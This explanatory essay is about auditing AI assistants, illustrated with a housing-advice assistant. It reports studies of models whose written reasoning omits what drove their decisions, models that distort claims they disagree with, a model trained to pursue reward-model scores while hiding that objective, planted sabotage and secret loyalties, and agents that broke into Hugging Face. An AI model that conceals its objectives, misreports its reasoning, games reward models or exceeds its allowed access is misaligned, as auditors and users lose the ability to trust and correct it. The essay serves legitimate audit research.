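The same failure would matter a great deal in legal advice. Suppose the housing assistant finds two conflicting rulings on damp and tells the tenant about only one. The tenant will think the law is settled, and only an auditor who already knows both rulings will notice the omission. If the findings hold for larger models, access to the model's internals could help auditors catch such omissions even when they don't know the rulings. Software could flag answers in which the model strongly favoured one source without mentioning a conflict,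 and lawyers could read those first.

### Written reasons and actual reasons

An auditor could also ask the assistant to explain its advice, or read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. But both are outputs of the model, and they may leave out whatever changed the answer.

Researchers often test whether a model's explanation is complete by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, a complete explanation should mention the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study that found reasoning models acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time. The paper also cites an earlier keyword analysis, which found acknowledgements in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. An auditor who read only the final answers would have missed most of the acknowledgements.

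These percentages depend on how researchers count. In *Lie to Me* (2026), models acknowledged hints 69.7% of the time according to one automated grader and 82.6% according to another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers cannot observe a model's decision-making directly, so they rely on indirect measures that can disagree.

Explanations can also omit influences that researchers did not plant as hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of hiring, loan and university admissions applications that differed in one feature, then checked whether the models' written reasoning cited that feature. In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with minority religious affiliations 3.7 percentage points more often than those with majority ones. It cited religion in only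 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant but as outweighed by good credit for the other.

A model's written reasoning can also hide changes to what a source says. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarise documents containing claims that the models would accept or reject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported claims faithfully 32.3 percentage points less often when it disagreed with them. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning first and then altered a claim, the reasoning usually discussed structure or style without mentioning whether the claim was true. Summaries of political, moral and other subjective material were much more faithful, with every model scoring at least 86.6% when it summarised directly. Models may therefore be more likely to "correct"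 a claim they treat as false than to rewrite one side of a political dispute.

An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the fact it relies on. If the assistant advises against withholding rent because the tenant hasn't given notice, the auditor can add that the tenant has given notice and ask again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with small open models whose stated reason for rejecting an option was that its description lacked some fact, such as a date of death. The models were more likely to choose that option when the fact was added than when an irrelevant sentence was added, but the difference was clear in only one of three sets of tests. In about 32% of specific complaints, the description already included the supposedly missing fact.

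### Whether outputs are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than the model's outputs. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. With outputs alone, it is also hard to test parts of a system separately, explain its decisions or repair it. An auditor with access to the model's internals can search for failures more efficiently, or retrain the model to see whether harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove come back.

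Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms from their outputs, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on the blog mathbabe. O'Neil uses all the available historical data, which shows how a system treated real people. O'Neil argues that auditors should decide whether something is going wrong and engineers should find the cause. On this view, combining the two jobs would create a conflict of interest, because an auditor paid to fix problems has a reason to find them. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, O'Neil doesn't care how it reasons.

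Which of them is right depends on what the auditor wants to claim.

| Claim | Are outputs enough? |
|---|---|
| The assistant treated past applicants with the same finances differently by race | Yes, with good records or paired tests. O'Neil is right that the auditor doesn't need to know the cause. |
| The assistant's explanations leave out something that affects its decisions | Often. Arcuschin and colleagues showed this without internals access. |
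| A particular internal signal causes the difference | No. Casper and colleagues are right that the auditor has to examine or alter the model's internals. |
| The assistant will stay fair after the bank changes its instructions | Only for instructions the auditor has tested. Internals may suggest which others to try. |
| No input will ever cause a serious failure | No, but current internals methods can't establish this for a large model either. |

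O'Neil's case is strongest for a lending system with years of records. A new housing assistant has none, and its developer may replace the model before enough build up. Even with thousands of past answers, the auditor would need lawyers to identify the harmful ones.

Casper and colleagues are right that a finite number of questions can't guarantee how a system will behave on every input, but they acknowledge that thorough analysis of a large model's internals is still an unsolved problem. The failed search for race features in Gemma shows that auditors are still far from being able to certify that a model contains no forbidden signal. For now, internals are more useful for finding suspicious behaviour to test than for ruling it out. Researchers can compare levels of access directly, for example by hiding an objective in a model and asking auditors with different levels of access to find it.

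Developers worry that giving auditors access to model internals could leak valuable models. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their tests through a restricted connection that doesn't let them copy the weights, or visit the developer and work on site, as nuclear inspectors do.

### Disputes that internals can't settle

Suppose an auditor finds a signal in the housing assistant that represents hardship among current tenants, and removing it changes the assistant's advice on the rent cap from "adopt" to "reject". The auditor has learned that the recommendation depends on this signal. But supporters and opponents of the cap will still disagree about whether the assistant gave hardship too much weight, and the activations can't show who is right.

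A probe for truth would have the same limit. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes represent something like the truth of a statement in their activations. An auditor could train a probe on settled points of law and use it to test whether the assistant treats "one damp bedroom justifies withholding rent" as true. At best, this would reveal the model's own view, which lawyers who disagree would have no reason to accept. The probe could still be useful if it suggests that the assistant treats one answer as settled while telling tenants that the question is open. The auditor could then check whether the assistant's practical advice consistently favours that answer.

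## Examining training data and development records

Suppose an auditor finds that the housing assistant favours landlords. Its activations may show where in the model this bias is represented, but not what caused it. The model could have learned it from its training text or from the people who rated its answers, or the developer could have recently added an instruction. Development records can help identify the cause, and they can also show whether a good test score can be trusted.

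| Record | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|
| Training text | Had the model already read the test questions, or the judgments in the test cases? |
| Places and dates in the training text | Does the text cover this city's law and its latest amendment? |
| Ratings, and the instructions to raters | Whose view of a contested question did training reward? |
| System prompt and contracts | Does an instruction or a payment favour one party? |
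| The developer's own tests | Did the developer know of a weakness, or publish only its best scores? |

### Test questions in the training text

An assistant can score well on a test because it was trained on the test questions and answers, which researchers call contamination. Suppose an assistant answers 155 of 200 housing questions correctly, or 77.5%. The auditor searches the training text and finds 60 of the questions there with their answers. The assistant got 57 of those 60 right (95%) but only 98 of the other 140 (70%). Few tenants will ask a question from the training text, so 70% is the better estimate of how often the assistant will answer them correctly.

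The 60 questions might also have been easier, since well-known questions are more likely to be online. To check, the auditor can change a fact in each question, such as whether the tenant gave notice, so that the right answer changes. If the assistant keeps giving the old answer, it is probably relying on memory.

Testing a model on past court cases requires the same care as backtesting it on past policies, because a model trained on a judgment can repeat the result without applying the law to the facts.

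An auditor who doesn't have the training text can give the model the first half of a distinctive passage and see whether it produces the rest. Waight, Yang and colleagues tried this on commercial models in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), using phrases from media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. The models produced the expected ending 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they did for ordinary web text. A correct ending is good evidence that a distinctive passage was in the training data, but a wrong ending is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because models can't reproduce most of the text they were trained on.

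Publishing a test lets outsiders check it but may also ruin it. *There is no free benchmark*, by Guha, Zhang and colleagues, cites tests that became unusable after somebody posted them online and the questions ended up in training data.

A score can mislead even without contamination. Paxton AI, a legal technology company, advertised accuracy above 94% on what it called the "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". Guha and colleagues explain that the test involved identifying whether one case had explicitly overruled another, a task so easy that simple word-counting models get nearly everything right. After Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool hallucinated on a third of their questions, its owner, Thomson Reuters, reported an internal error rate of 10%. Different questions might explain the gap, but outsiders can't tell without seeing how the company built its test.

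### Gaps in places and dates

The right answer to a question about eviction can depend on the county and the year. Guha and colleagues note that a thorough test might need new questions for every county, every year. Few testers could do that, but training records can help an auditor decide what to test. For example, suppose the training text contains 900 pages about withholding rent in a city, and only 12 were written after an amendment required tenants to pay the withheld rent into a court account. The assistant may well describe the old rule, so the auditor should add questions about the amendment to the test.

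The count doesn't prove that the advice is wrong, because the assistant may look up the current code before it answers. A large number of pages doesn't prove good coverage either, since many could come from one source. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

### Ratings, instructions and commercial terms

After learning from text, most models are trained further on example answers and on ratings, in which people or other models pick the better of two answers. On a contested question, the ratings can determine which of several defensible answers the model learns to give.

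Suppose raters compared 1,000 pairs of answers about withholding rent and chose the more cautious answer in 800. If the instructions told them to prefer the answer with less legal risk, the 80% reflects the developer's policy. If the instructions left the choice open and most of the raters had worked for landlords, it may reflect their backgrounds. The auditor needs both the instructions and some facts about the raters to distinguish these explanations. Knowing how the developer handled disagreements among raters also helps, because if the training data includes only the majority's choice, the model may have learned to treat a disputed question as settled.

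A system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation, can change advice without any training. The housing assistant's prompt might include the line "Encourage tenants to try the city's mediation service before withholding rent." That could be sensible, or it could protect a council that is itself a landlord. The auditor can ask the same questions with and without the line and count how often the recommendation changes. The auditor should also read contracts and, if a law firm pays for each referral, check whether the assistant sends tenants there when free legal help would do.

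These causes are hard to tell apart by looking only at a model's outputs. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a model's region of origin affects its training data, the languages it supports and the moderation rules its developer applies. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes government regulations that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. A search of the training text would not reveal such a rule.

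### Tracing a political leaning to its source

Waight and colleagues have some of the best evidence that training data can give a language model a political leaning, because they changed the data and measured the effect. They first searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models, for passages matching Chinese state-coordinated media. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched. This was 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

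The researchers then gave Llama 2, an open model, extra training on this kind of media. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. If the extra training had no effect, the figure would have been about 50%.

Commercial models show a similar pattern. In a blinded comparison, nine people compared answers to the same prompts in Chinese and English. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 75.3% of the time. This part of the study can't establish the cause, because the researchers couldn't inspect or change the models' training data. Ratings or developers' instructions might also differ between languages.

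Most auditors can't retrain a model, so they will have to rely on a correlation between its training data and its answers. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open model families and used AI models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most documents were neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.7 to 2.6 times in the data for initial training, and by 4.5 to 6.3 times in the data for later training. They then compared the stances in the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The average correlation was 0.88, out of a maximum of 1.

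That figure is less conclusive than it looks. The stances in the initial training datasets also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model would probably match a rival's training data almost as well as its own, and with only eight issues the difference would be very hard to detect. Ceron and colleagues say that their results don't establish causation.

The link to training data is weaker for legal opinions. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) compared eight language models' opinions on 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, with the views in training text. The researchers used keywords to find relevant documents and had a model score how strongly each one supported the court's decision. They had the exact text used in initial training for only two of the eight models, both versions of OLMo, whose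 opinions had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with the scores for that text. Most models' opinions did not correlate significantly with those of surveyed Americans.

Xu and colleagues found no significant link between models' opinions and the data used in later training, while Ceron and colleagues found correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 between the two for a newer version of OLMo. An auditor who wants to know where a model's leaning came from should therefore ask for the data from every stage of training. Even complete data wouldn't show that the leaning is a mistake. A model could agree with a ruling only because its training text supported it and still be right about the law.

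### A blind audit of a hidden objective

One way to measure the value of access is to plant a fault and ask auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would get high scores from reward models (programs that score answers during training), even when users would prefer something else. The model also learned to hide this objective, and the four teams that investigated it didn't know what was wrong.

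Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included searching the training data and using interpretability tools, which look for meaning in the model's activations. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its replies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) treats this difference as evidence about access.

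The audit is thin evidence that access helps. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. The audit also can't show whether training data or model internals mattered more, because the successful teams had both.

Unlike people who already know the answer, new copies of an AI agent can repeat an audit. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the same model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The interpretability tools and a tool that searched the training data by meaning were both key to its success. In one example, the agent used interpretability tools to guess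 that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. Anthropic developed the agent on this audit, so the success rates may not carry over to other audits.

The audit was also well suited to searching the training data, because the model had learned from documents that described the flaws of reward models, and an auditor could find the explanation there in plain English. A housing assistant might instead learn to favour landlords from thousands of ratings, none of which mentions landlords as a group.

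### Newer comparisons of access

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covered many more faults but didn't test access to training data. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in 56 models and trained the models not to disclose them. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. When the agent used ordinary chat, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts.

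The best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without using the target model's internals. They had a second AI model write many varied prompts, for example by supplying the first words of the target's reply. Tools that used internals helped with some targets, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average among models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. But a steering method meant to make the models more honest cut overall success to 22.3%.

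This is encouraging for auditors who can't get the weights, but some of the best tools need more access than a chat window gives. Most chatbots, for example, don't let users write the start of the reply. A city could ask its supplier for that feature, which would reveal much less than the weights would.

More access doesn't always help an auditor. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for biases planted in clinical models. All three methods that used the models' internals helped it find racial bias, but one of them, steering, made it worse at finding age bias.

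Goyal and colleagues found that the value of access to a model's internals depends on the task. For estimating how differently a small model treated two groups, asking more questions usually helped more than seeing the internals. But when a dishonest developer reported the model's answer to a different question, a detector that used only the answers did no better than guessing. A city testing for unequal treatment should therefore ask for more queries first if it trusts its supplier, but it needs access to the internals if it suspects the supplier of faking answers.

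Their third task was to detect lies by language models, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A detector trained on 100 transcripts with access to one internal layer scored 0.92, while one trained on 3,000 transcripts without that access scored 0.90. With the most data and full access, the average was 0.99, but it fell to 0.67 on kinds of lie the detector hadn't seen in training, so an auditor buying a lie detector should ask which kinds it was trained on.

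Auditors also do better when the model doesn't conceal what it is doing. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI agent picked out all three saboteurs among five models without accusing the other two. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide their actions.

### What the files can miss

The largest dataset that Ceron and colleagues studied takes up about four terabytes. At six bytes a word, one person reading without a break would need more than 5,000 years to finish it. The researchers analysed a sample of about 474,000 documents instead.

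A sample of that size is good for measuring common features but can miss rare ones. Suppose 6,400 slanted documents, the number that changed Llama 2, are scattered among 5 billion others. A random sample of 500,000 would miss all of them more than half the time. The documents would probably have less effect when scattered than they did as extra training at the end, but a developer could also add them at the end. A keyword search would work better if the auditor knew what to look for.

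The files may also be incomplete. Of the three model families in Ceron and colleagues' study, only OLMo 3 had public data from later training. Xu and colleagues had to use public substitutes for several models' training data because the developers had filtered the original data, added to it or kept it private. If the city's supplier built the assistant on another company's model, it may never have seen that model's training data.

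Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. The auditor therefore has to test the finished assistant, no matter how complete and clean its files look.

### Who can get access

Anyone can download the training data of a fully open model such as OLMo. For most commercial models, the developer decides which data and records to share, and with whom. Goyal and colleagues describe the terms of the only outside investigation into a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could examine only seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

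Developers worry about exposing trade secrets and personal data, but some requests avoid both problems. An auditor could give the developer a list of test questions and watch its staff search the training text for them, so that the text never leaves the developer's premises. The list should also include a few passages known to be in the text, to check that the search works.

Public tests would reduce the need for private access, but Guha and colleagues argue that nobody in the legal market is well placed to run them:

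- Vendors have the money and the technical skill, but they gain by choosing tasks their products do well. Client confidentiality can also stop them seeing how lawyers use those products.
- Law firms know what real work looks like. But a firm that finds the best tool has an advantage over its competitors and little reason to share it.
- Academics are more independent, but they often can't get the products. Publication rules typically make them release their test questions, which limits how long the test stays useful.
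- Public bodies have a duty to the public but usually lack the expertise and funding.

They suggest different ways to organize testing, depending on the budget. A well-funded tester could copy the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has evaluated face recognition since 1994 and keeps its test data private so that vendors can't prepare for it. If there is less money, vendors, buyers, academics and public bodies could share the work, although large law firms might steer it towards their own needs. The cheapest option is a grant for one narrow test, such as whether AI can tell which terms in a lease are enforceable. A group of cities could probably afford such a grant, and the test would be directly useful to tenants.

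### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and, with some exceptions for open models, to keep technical documentation for regulators. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A city's auditor has no such right, and the public summary is too general to show whether a particular judgment was in a model's training data.

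The Act comes closest to regulating the quality of legal advice in its rules for high-risk systems, which set requirements for training data and accuracy. These rules cover AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, and AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. They generally would not cover an assistant that only explains to tenants their rights.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, and requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues note that the law defines these incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk, so even the Hugging Face break-in didn't have to be reported. Another California law, AB 2013, is more useful for checking coverage because it requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level description of their training data, including when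 they collected it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, but that law doesn't cover housing advice.

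Illinois goes furthest. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). From 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. They must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish, according to Wilson Sonsini. But DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report.

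Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit covers compliance with the Act and the developer's internal controls, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers only to the Act's framework requirements. Either way, the main subject is catastrophic risk. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists risk assessment, cybersecurity, internal governance and incident reports, but not the accuracy of ordinary answers. A developer could therefore pass the audit even if its model wrongly told tenants that written notice was unnecessary.

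Guha and colleagues observe that most new rules on legal AI apply to the people who use it rather than to the products. Lawyers have a professional duty to give competent advice and to understand the risks of the technology they rely on, but a tenant who asks the assistant directly has no lawyer bound by that duty. If the city wants its auditor to see the rating instructions, the system prompt or the training data, it will probably have to require access in its contract with the supplier.
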